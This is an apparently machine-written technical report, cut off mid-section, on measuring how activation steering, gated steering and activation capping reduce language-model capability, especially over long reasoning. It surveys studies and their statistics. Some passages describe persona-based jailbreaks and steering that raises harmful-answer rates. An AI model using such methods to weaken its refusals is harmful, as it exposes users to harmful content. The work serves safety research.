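# Measuring the capability cost of internal-state interventions on long reasoning tasks

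## Internal-state interventions and what counts as a capability cost

An internal-state intervention changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers the model computes between its input and output, whereas a prompt alters only the input. Researchers have used such interventions to strengthen refusals, increase truthfulness, shorten a model's reasoning and keep a chatbot in its usual character. Most need no retraining, and an operator can turn them on and off. But a model altered for one purpose may get worse at others. Developers commonly report that this does not happen. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that reduces harmful replies "without degrading capabilities". Checking such a claim requires a definition of degradation and a measurement that still works when the model writes thousands of words before it answers.

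### What the model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. For each token it computes a long vector of numbers and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steers toward shorter reasoning, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it, which is why researchers call the running total the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

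$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:t}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Only attention brings in information from other tokens, all of which come earlier in the text. The MLP, a small neural network, processes only token $t$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

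Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activation. It then takes a weighted sum of the values, in which an earlier token's value gets more weight the better its key matches the current token's query. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same for the rest of the output, the model stores them in an attention cache (usually called the KV cache) instead of recomputing them.

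The cache matters here because it lets an edit keep affecting later tokens. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, trace how a change to one activation spreads through the remaining layers at the same token and into later tokens. An edit after layer 20, for example, alters the keys and values that the layers above store for that token, and the model uses those at every later step. The edit may also change the next word, which then stays in the context. Zhu and Zhu edited only the first one or five positions and still found an effect on how the model formatted its final answer after the intervening reasoning. Their experiments do not show whether the effect persisted through the altered activations or the altered words.

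The length of the reasoning depends on the model. Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before they answer, and these chains include false starts and second thoughts. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks and found that the reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences, with far more backtracking and more statements of doubt.

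Reasoning gets much longer as problems get harder. In Vitenko's tests, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1,813 tokens on easy school arithmetic and 5,602 on competition-style mathematics. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that the larger Qwen3-32B averaged 12,152 and 15,606 thinking tokens on two recent years of a hard mathematics contest. On research-level problems, the 2026 frontier models in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) averaged between about 22,000 tokens (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 80,000 (Claude Opus 4.6). Failed attempts were longer than successful ones for every model with both figures. For Opus 4.6, they took 82,400 tokens, compared with 43,800 for successful attempts. An intervention that acts at every token therefore acts most often on the problems the model has the most trouble solving.

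### Steering, gating and regularising

Steering is the simplest of the three interventions that concern this report. The operator picks a layer and adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream there:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form as a common interface for comparing steering methods. The direction $v$ determines which behaviour changes, and the size and sign of $\alpha$ determine how strong the push is and which way it goes. The formula does not specify where in the text the addition happens. Some methods apply it only at the last token of the prompt, and others at every token the model writes. Vitenko's method applies it at paragraph breaks in the chain of thought, starting from the 256th token.

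Steering strengths do not carry over from one model to another. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured an average activation length of 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 for Gemma-2-9B at the layers they steered. When they steered reasoning length, Llama's output stayed intact only for $\alpha$ between roughly −6 and +8, while Gemma's stayed intact at ±200. Vitenko partly avoids this problem by scaling each added vector to the activation it is added to, so $\alpha = 1$ adds a vector as long as the activation itself, which is a large change.

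The usual way to obtain $v$ is to collect activations from text that shows the behaviour and from text that does not, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

$D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets of examples, and $a(p)$ is the activation the model computes on example $p$. Whatever the two sets have in common should cancel, leaving a vector that points toward the behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues built a backtracking vector this way. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 chains of thought, took the activations in and just before the passages where the model abandoned an approach, and subtracted the average over the full dataset. The model backtracked more when they added this vector and less when they subtracted it. The cancellation is never perfect, though. If backtracking passages tend to come from harder problems,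 the vector also partly represents problem difficulty, and subtracting it removes some of that too.

Gating adds the same vector, but only when a monitor fires. A monitor is a detector that turns an activation into a score $m(h)$. Often it is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's components with weights fitted on labelled examples. With a threshold $\tau$, the intervention becomes

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(h) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

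The gated model is identical to the original on text where the monitor does not fire. Its capability cost therefore depends on how often the monitor fires when it should not, and each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. The gated intervention of Lu and colleagues measures how far the activations lie along a direction associated with the model's normal assistant character, and pulls them back only when they leave the usual range. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead uses a probe to set the steering strength separately for each token, so $g(h)$ can take values other than 0 and 1.

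A regulariser moves the intervention into training. The developer adds the monitor's score, averaged over the training text, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, m(h)$$

The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much task performance is traded for a lower score during training. Training changes the model's weights, so the change is present at every token of every output without any later edits to the activations. The natural baseline is a model given the same training with $\lambda = 0$, because comparing with the model before this training would mix the effect of the penalty with that of the additional training.

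### Capability cost

Give the unmodified and the modified model the same $n$ questions, and let $s_i$ and $s_i'$ be their scores on question $i$. The capability cost is the average loss:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - s_i')$$

A positive $C$ means the intervention made the model worse at the task, and a negative $C$ means it helped. $C$ is easy to confuse with the intended effect, which is the change in behaviour the intervention was meant to produce, and with fluency, which is whether the output still reads as connected prose.

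In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured style, coherence and accuracy on the same outputs. They steered Llama-8B toward 14 styles, such as humorous, empathetic or technical, while it reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions, and had a second model grade the replies. The steering worked, raising the style score from 2.78 to 3.34, but coherence fell from 4.57 to 2.24 on a five-point scale. Accuracy dropped from 64.1% to 46.3%, a capability cost of about 18 percentage points.

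Although fluency and accuracy fell together there, a quick check for garbled text could not replace a task score. Across individual replies, coherence and correctness had a correlation of only about 0.30, so coherence accounts for some 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. Vitenko's results support this. In 200 pairs of solutions to problems that both versions had solved, a judge model rated 83.5% of the steered solutions good enough to teach from, against 85.0% of the originals. But the same steering lowered accuracy by about three points over the whole problem set, which included problems the steered version failed to solve.

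Some outputs never reach an answer because the model loops, stops immediately, or hits the token limit mid-reasoning. Bhandari and Wade call these termination failures, mark them wrong on the capability test, and report their frequency separately. Luo and Chen also count a run that exhausts its budget as wrong. This is the right treatment, because discarding unfinished outputs removes the cases in which the intervention did the most harm. A shorter output is not a capability cost in itself, and it is the goal in Vitenko's work.

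A capability cost also means little unless we know how much the intervention changed the behaviour, because any steering vector is harmless at a low enough strength. Bhandari and Wade therefore define cost as $\mathrm{cap}(0) - \mathrm{cap}(\alpha^*)$, where cap is task accuracy and $\alpha^*$ is the strength at which the behaviour has moved by a set fraction of its largest observed shift (half, where possible). Comparing interventions at $\alpha^*$ matches them on effect, so a weak method is not mistaken for a safe one.

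### "No significant difference" and "less than two points"

The measured capability cost is an estimate from a limited set of questions, and a different set would have given a different number. Testing both models on the same questions removes much of the noise, because the estimate then depends only on the paired differences $s_i - s_i'$. With right-or-wrong scoring, the difference is 1 if only the original model answers question $i$ correctly, −1 if only the modified model does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail, however easy or hard the question is.

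A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true average in about 95 of 100 repetitions. One common method, the bootstrap, redraws the questions at random with replacement, recomputes the average thousands of times, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. It must redraw questions rather than individual calls, because repeated calls show how consistently the model handles a question but add no new questions. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 contest problems five times under each of two settings, and treated the results as evidence from 30 problems, not 150.

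Researchers call a difference not significant if the interval contains zero. This does not mean there was no loss, though readers tend to take it that way. In Vitenko's data, steering lowered the score by 4.7 points in an early test on 150 questions with one attempt at each, and the interval ran from −4.5 to 13.8. That loss is not significant, but the interval also includes a loss of 13 points, so the test rules out almost nothing that a user would worry about. In a later test on 997 questions with four attempts at each, the score fell by 0.78 points, with an interval from 0.27 to 1.29. This loss is statistically significant, but even the upper end of the interval is a small loss.

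The second result is the reassuring one, although only the first could carry the phrase "no significant difference". (The tests differed in more than size. The 150 were mostly questions the model sometimes failed, and the steering acted at every paragraph break. The 997 were questions the model had solved four times out of four. So they are not two estimates of one quantity, but the logic does not depend on that.)

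A claim of preserved capability needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss the developer will accept. The claim holds if the whole interval for the measured loss lies below that margin. The margin has to be fixed before the test, because anyone who has already seen the interval can choose a margin that fits it. Vitenko set it at two points in advance. The 997-question test passes because its interval ends at 1.29 points, but the 150-question test fails. A test on 500 harder problems also fails. It found a loss of 3.05 points, with an interval from 1.70 to 4.40, so there was a definite loss, but it may or may not exceed two points.

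Bhandari and Wade use a closely related method, an equivalence test with a margin of three points in either direction, to examine whether compressing a model changes how much steering reduces its capability. The possible verdicts are Equivalent, Meaningfully Worse and Inconclusive. All six of their single-model comparisons were Inconclusive. Under the looser convention, most of the six would have been reported as "no significant difference".

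### The benchmarks

Five public tests recur in the experiments below. They differ in how graders score them and, more importantly here, in how much the model writes.

- MMLU has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Evaluators commonly put five solved examples in the prompt, as in the data behind *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), and compare the probabilities of the four answer letters, in which case the model writes nothing. This is answer-logit scoring. Some, like Sprejer and colleagues, let the model reason first.
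- GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all school-level word problems, and graders check the final number. An ordinary model needs a few hundred tokens; Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode averaged 1,813 on the easier ones.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems in five levels of difficulty. A program checks whether the final expression equals the reference answer, and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 5,602 tokens.
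- AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Qwen3-32B spent 12,000 to 16,000 tokens on a problem.
- IFEval tests obedience to instructions that a program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words". Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built about 500 prompts from 25 types of instruction. The dataset description in *GAPO* (2025) distinguishes strict scoring from a loose version that forgives common variations. Replies run from a line to several hundred words, depending on what the prompt demands.

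Steering applied only to the newest token edits a model's activations once per MMLU question if the answer is scored from the probabilities of the answer letters. On the 2025 AIME, the same steering would edit Qwen3-32B's activations more than 15,000 times per problem.

Editing fewer tokens appears to preserve more capability. Zhu and Zhu found, across four models and five tasks, that steering one to five tokens often kept most of the intended effect and preserved more capability than steering every token. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that a baseline method gave respectable MMLU scores when it edited only the last token of the prompt, but when it edited all tokens, the output at its best settings collapsed into fragments of web addresses.

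Yet making many edits does not necessarily do much damage. One of the methods Luo and Chen tested adds a fixed vector at every step of the chain of thought. Across 528 problems that took about 10,000 tokens each without steering, accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The vector also shortened the reasoning by only 5%, so the intervention may have been weak. If an intervention acts once in a short test and thousands of times in a long one, it is unclear how much we can conclude about the long test from a good result on the short one.

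## What published claims of preserved capability rest on

The claim that activation capping reduces harmful replies without hurting capability rests on four tests with fairly short answers. Lu and colleagues ran them on two models, neither of which reasoned at length before answering. Other benchmarks cover more methods and more kinds of side effect, and several show large losses, but they also rely mostly on short answers or on multiple-choice scores that need no written answer.

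### Activation capping along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space that measures how far a model has moved from its trained character, the helpful AI assistant. They wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model had taken on the role, and they averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers for each role. They also averaged the activations from answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis at a given layer, written $v$, is this Assistant average minus the mean of the averages for all the roles that passed the judge, so it is a difference of averages like the steering vectors described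 earlier.

A large projection of an activation onto $v$ means the model is behaving like the Assistant. As a check, Lu and colleagues computed the direction along which the role averages differ most, without using the Assistant's answers. It pointed much the same way as $v$, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they studied.

Ordinary steering would add a fixed multiple of $v$ to every activation. Capping sets a minimum instead:

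$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation onto the axis, and $\tau$ is the cap. If $v$ has length one and the cap is 5, an activation with projection 7 gives $\min(2, 0) = 0$ and is unchanged. An activation with projection 3 gives $-2$, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. Lu and colleagues applied this at every token. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped eight consecutive layers of Qwen3-32B (46 to 53, out of 64) and 16 of Llama-3.3-70B (56 to 71, out of 80).

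The test of the cap used 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, such as an extremist or a fraudster. On the unmodified models, these prompts had success rates between 65.3% and 88.5%. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. This is a relative reduction, so a model that started in that range would still give harmful answers to roughly 26% to 35% of the prompts.

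Lu and colleagues set the cap $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections in a pool of 912,000 samples, which mixed Assistant answers with role-play. They note that this is also roughly the average projection of an ordinary Assistant answer. Unless the distribution is very lopsided, roughly half of ordinary answers have an average projection below the cap, so the intervention routinely alters harmless text.

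In simulated conversations, technical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The cap may therefore change little of the text on a benchmark of school arithmetic problems such as GSM8K. If so, a good score would show that the cap rarely interferes with arithmetic, but not how well the model does arithmetic when the cap does act. Recording the share of tokens that the cap changed in each test would settle how often it acts, and is easy to do.

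### What the four capability tests can show

The four tests were IFEval (541 problems), MMLU-Pro (1,400 sampled problems), GSM8K (1,000 sampled problems) and EQ-Bench (171 problems). MMLU-Pro is a harder relative of MMLU, and EQ-Bench scores emotional understanding. Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected the cap might weaken the model's soft skills. They capped every token in all four tests, so the intervention had a real chance to do damage. That is an advantage over tests that steer only the last token of a prompt, where the intervention may have little effect.

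The paper's text describes performance as unaffected and gives no confidence intervals, but we can estimate how wide they would be. Call a question a flip if the model answers it correctly under one condition and wrongly under the other. If a fraction $f$ of $n$ questions flip, about equally often in each direction, the 95% interval for the capability cost extends on either side by about

$$1.96\sqrt{f/n}$$

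The paper's text does not give $f$ either, so the table shows three plausible values.

| Test | Questions | 5% flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | ±1.9 points | ±2.7 | ±3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,400 | ±1.2 | ±1.7 | ±2.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 |

EQ-Bench gives graded scores, so flips do not apply. If the change per question had a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, the interval for the mean change would be about ±2.2 points.

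If every test showed a loss of exactly zero and 10% of answers flipped, the MMLU-Pro result would rule out a two-point loss, the GSM8K result would be borderline, and the IFEval result would not rule it out. Tests of this size can support a claim something like "no loss above three points on short tasks". That is good enough for many uses, but it is a weaker claim than "without degrading capabilities".

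Lu and colleagues chose their setting by trying four levels of the cap and three widths of layer range at a series of depths. They scored the combinations on the jailbreak prompts and the four benchmarks, picked the one with the best trade-off, and reported its benchmark results. They don't mention using separate questions for the final measurement. A setting picked as the best of many on noisy scores tends to look better than it is, because the choice favours settings whose scores were raised by chance.

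A rough calculation suggests that the bias is modest. If 50 settings had the same true loss and independent errors, the one with the lowest measured loss would look about 2.2 standard errors too good on average. If, as before, 10% of questions flip and EQ-Bench has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the sum of the four losses is about 2.2 points. The bias would then be about five points on the sum, or a little over one point per test. The real figure is probably smaller, because the settings shared questions, overlapped in layers and were also judged on jailbreak resistance. The bias does not overturn the result, but one point is a large part of a two-point margin. Choosing the setting on half the questions and reporting its loss on the other half would remove the bias but widen the intervals.

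Lu and colleagues ranked the settings by summing the percentage changes over the four benchmarks, so a 4% gain on EQ-Bench could cancel a 4% loss on GSM8K. This is a problem because some settings did slightly improve some scores in their tests.

For a follow-up experiment described in an appendix, Lu and colleagues switched from the Transformers library to vLLM, a faster program for running language models, and the switch alone lowered scores by 2–3%. They attribute the larger losses in that experiment partly to the software. That difference is as large as the capability losses at issue here, so the modified and unmodified models need to run on the same software.

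None of this bears much on long reasoning. Qwen3-32B can think before it answers, but Lu and colleagues turned that mode off, and Llama-3.3-70B has no reasoning training. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B writes 12,000 or more tokens per AIME problem, so a cap on eight layers would have about 97,000 chances to act on each problem. Where a chain of thought would fall on the axis is also unclear. Lu and colleagues built the axis from finished answers to a user, and a chain of thought full of false starts and self-questioning might have quite different projections. They recommend repeating the work on reasoning models.

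### One strength, chosen on separate data

Ding and colleagues avoid the selection problem in FaithSteer-BENCH by choosing each method's steering strength on separate calibration data and keeping it fixed in every later test. They steer models toward or away from eight behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and measure capability on MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (language understanding). A method passes the capability check if accuracy falls by no more than two points.

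The results depended heavily on the method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive activation addition, which uses the difference between average activations, changed the four scores by between −0.4 and +1.0 points. A vector from principal component analysis, which takes the direction of greatest variation among the same kind of activation differences, lowered RACE by 20.4 points, OpenBookQA by 16.3 and MMLU by 14.4, but raised GLUE by 3.6. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, a vector made the same way lowered RACE by only 4.1 points and slightly raised MMLU. So a finding that steering preserves MMLU does not carry over to other methods, or even to a larger model in the same family.

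In one comparison in the data, the two interventions had nearly the same steering effect. When Ding and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusal, contrastive activation addition and a probe-based method called ITI both raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77. Average accuracy on the capability tests rose by 1.5 points with contrastive activation addition and fell by 11.3 points with ITI, so weaker steering does not explain why contrastive activation addition preserved capability in this case.

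The two-point tolerance is less strict than it looks, because Ding and colleagues apply it to the measured change rather than to the end of a confidence interval. For the two Llama models, every change they list is a multiple of 0.125 points. That would fit averages over eight behaviours if each accuracy came from 100 questions or was rounded to the nearest point. If each of the four sets had 100 questions, and 10% of the 400 answers flipped between right and wrong, the interval for one behaviour would be about ±3.1 points, which is wider than the tolerance.

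In the benchmark's stress tests, Ding and colleagues check whether steering still changes the behaviour after they add role instructions, relabel the answer options, translate the questions into Chinese, or encode them in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Role instructions had mixed effects. On hallucination questions, a role prompt lowered the target probability for steered Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.78 to 0.67, but on refusal it raised the probability for Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86.

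Base64 appears to make steering ineffective, but the evidence is weak. In the main comparison, the target probability under Base64 is between 0.46 and 0.51 for every model and method, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. Models of this size may be unable to read Base64, in which case steering could have failed because they didn't understand the question.

Ding and colleagues measure capability only on clean inputs, so we cannot tell from the stress tests whether the capability loss also grows under stress. Both the behaviour and the capability tests use the probabilities of fixed answer options, so the models write no reasoning in any of them. The double-digit losses therefore show that an intervention can do serious damage before the model generates any text. A small loss on the same tests is much weaker evidence of what would happen over thousands of tokens.

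### Comparison with a prompt

Prompting matters as a baseline alongside the unmodified model. If a sentence in the prompt changes the behaviour just as much, an operator has little reason to edit activations and lose accuracy.

Sprejer and colleagues directly compared prompting with steering by Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be humorous", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds internal features that distinguish them, and returns a set of edits to those features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For the prompting condition, Sprejer and colleagues put the request in the prompt.

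In the paper's summary, accuracy with steering falls from 66% to 46% on Llama-8B and from 87% to 73% on Llama-70B. These drops are measured from the scores with prompting, which caused no loss on either model. Measured from the unmodified models' scores, the losses are slightly smaller, at 18 points for Llama-8B and 12 points for Llama-70B, which scored 85.5% unmodified.

These averages hide large differences between styles. Steering Llama-8B toward a concise style left accuracy at 60.8%, but steering it toward an educational one reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. On Llama-70B, a motivational style did worst, at 36.3%. Sprejer and colleagues report p-values but no confidence intervals. This hardly matters with losses this large, because even if the loss per question had a standard deviation of 40 points, the interval over 171 questions would be about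 ±6 points. The bigger limitation is that they tested only the vendor's default strength, since a lower setting might have changed the style somewhat and kept most of the accuracy.

The prompts also changed behaviour less than steering did. On Llama-8B, prompting raised the behaviour score by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and steering raised it by 0.56. On Llama-70B, the increases were 0.02 and 0.48. Prompting preserved the larger model's accuracy but barely changed its behaviour on average, so this is not a comparison at matched effect. The prompting effect was small partly because some styles had little room to improve. For example, the unmodified models already scored 4.9 out of 5 for professional tone. Combining prompting with steering gives a more informative comparison. On Llama-8B, the combination raised the score by 1.08 points, more than steering alone, and also kept accuracy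 higher, at 52.9%.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness in a much larger comparison that tests most of the steering methods at many strengths. It introduces SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, and uses it to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, for up to 500 concepts, and a judge model scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

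Eleven of the metrics measure side effects. For each one, Yang and colleagues take the loss relative to the unsteered model, divide it by the metric's full range and average the results with equal weights:

$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

$D_j$ is the normalised loss on metric $j$. They then plot $S$ against the concept score for every method and strength. On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had a higher $S$. The strongest competitor, A-PSR, is an all-layer version of the method in *Steer Like the LLM*. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the small model and 1.30 on the large one, with an $S$ of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

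A-PSR still reaches stronger effects than the prompt does, and someone who needs a very strong effect may accept its side effects. Yang and colleagues also found that some methods did better than the prompt on individual capability metrics. To test how much their result depends on weighting the metrics equally, they drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of draws, no method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects when all weightings were equally likely. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 88.6% on the small model and 92.1% on the large one. None of the eleven metrics requires long reasoning, so long reasoning had no weight in any of the draws.

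An average over eleven metrics can also hide a total loss on one of them. A model that lost every point on MATH and nothing elsewhere would have an $S$ of 0.09, which is lower than A-PSR's.

Yang and colleagues also repeated part of the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using interventions they had built in English. The table shows four methods on the 9-billion-parameter model. Relevance loss is the drop in how well the answer addresses the question, also on a scale from 0 to 2. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate steering vectors from a description of the concept, and DiffMean is the plain difference of means.

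| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 1.32 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

HyperSteer's intended effect carried over fully to the other languages, but its side effect nearly doubled. An operator who checked only the intended effect would have missed this. The same could happen when a developer moves from short answers to long reasoning, but a change of language is a different kind of shift, so we cannot use it to estimate how much the side effect might grow.

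The prompting result is limited because it concerns bringing a topic into an answer, which instructions do well. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes part of the prompt and can try to override the operator's instructions. Lu and colleagues' cap acts on activations that a user cannot edit directly, so it may be worth some loss of capability even where a prompt can change style with less loss.

### Side effects outside the capability tests

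Any list of benchmarks leaves most of a model's behaviour unmeasured. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure much more of it in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and disclosure of uncertainty, and built a steering vector for each behaviour on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each vector that worked, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. The slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength, averaged over prompts, measures how much steering one behaviour changes another, and these slopes form a matrix.

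Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Ong and colleagues limited each vector to strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so these side effects occurred in answers that still read normally.

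A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It runs from elaborate answers, with more initiative and explanation, to terse ones. If steering for an unrelated trait also makes a reasoning model terser, it could shorten the chain of thought, and the model might lose accuracy on hard problems while still doing well on easy ones. This is a guess, since Ong and colleagues did not measure task accuracy or test a model that reasons at length. They did find that response length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern reflects more than length.

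Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity between vectors, the usual shortcut for predicting side effects without running tests, works poorly. The shortcut is based on the assumption that two vectors pointing in different directions will not interfere with each other. The best version explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Part of the reason is that side effects, unlike cosine similarity, are not symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs.

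Their own forecast follows the perturbation through the model:

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$, $W$ is a linear map, fitted on ordinary text, that estimates what the vector becomes a few layers later, and $r_j$ is a probe that detects behaviour $j$ there. For the 10% of side effects that the forecast ranked largest, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of the change less accurately than a baseline that used only which behaviours tend to move under any steering. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

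Results on safety are more favourable to the geometric shortcut. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models toward traits such as openness and sycophancy and counted how often they complied with harmful requests. For five of the six, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in compliance between vectors under one type of jailbreak. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal. However, they scored refusal in answers to mostly harmless prompts, whereas Li and colleagues counted successful attacks. The shortcut may work for one well-studied direction under attack but fail more generally. Neither group identified a "reasoning direction" that a developer could compare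 a steering vector with.

Capability tests can also miss large changes in safety. Steering Qwen2.5-14B toward self-awareness raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, with no jailbreak in the prompt. A model could change in this way and still keep its full score on GSM8K.

### How much the models wrote

The table shows what each study measured. The entries on output length and uncertainty for Lu and colleagues and for Ong and colleagues refer to the main text of each paper.

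| Study | Tasks | Longest output allowed | Baseline | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, EQ-Bench | No limit given; thinking mode off | Uncapped model | No intervals in the text |
| Ding and colleagues | RACE, MMLU, OpenBookQA, GLUE | No generated text | Unsteered model | Average changes against a two-point tolerance |
| Sprejer and colleagues | 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning | No limit given | Unsteered model; prompted model | p-values |
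| Yang and colleagues | Eleven side-effect metrics, including MMLU, MATH and IFEval | 1,024 tokens | Unsteered model; prompting; fine-tuning | 95% intervals from resampling concepts |
| Ong and colleagues | 67 judged behaviours on 96 prompts | No limit given | Trend across steering strengths; random directions | Significance tests over prompts, corrected for the number of pairs |

SteerScope has the broadest coverage, but only two of its eleven side-effect metrics, MATH and IFEval, allow answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Five others, including MMLU, use answer-logit scoring, so the model generates nothing, and the remaining four limit answers to 128 or 150 tokens. The MATH problems all come from Level 1, the easiest, and Yang and colleagues ran them for 50 of the 500 concepts, with 20 problems each. They computed their intervals by resampling the concepts, each of which has its own set of questions,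 and they state that the intervals leave out the randomness of training, of further generations and of the judge.

A limit of 1,024 tokens suits the Gemma-2 models, which do not write long chains of thought, but it would be too short for a reasoning model. Qwen3-1.7B writes more than that on average even on easy school arithmetic, so the limit would cut off many of its answers. The steered and unsteered models would both score badly, and the difference between their scores would mostly reflect which one wrote less.

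Sprejer and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning and found some of the largest losses of accuracy. But their steering method, strength and models also differed from those in the other studies, and Ding and colleagues found comparable losses with no written reasoning, so these results don't establish that written reasoning exposes damage that shorter tests miss. Isolating the effect of length would require applying one intervention, at one strength, to the same model on both short and long tasks.

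## A multiple-choice test that could not register the intervention

Bhandari and Wade came close to making that comparison, though they set out to study something else. They planned to use MMLU to measure steering's effect on capability, found that steering did not change the score at all, and switched to a test in which the model writes out its reasoning.

Their main question was whether steering still works on compressed models. Storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 saves memory but makes the weights less exact, which might disturb the directions that steering relies on. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), ran each at all three precisions, and steered at one layer halfway through the model. One vector changed the sentiment of the text, scored by a classifier, and the other changed the length of the reasoning,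 measured in tokens. They left Gemma out of the sentiment experiments and ran every other combination of model, precision and vector five times, each time with fresh examples for building the vector and fresh test questions, for a total of 105 runs.

### One edit per question

Bhandari and Wade added the vector only at the newest token. With answer-logit scoring, the model processes the question in one forward pass and generates no text, so the newest token is the last token of the prompt and each MMLU question received a single edit.

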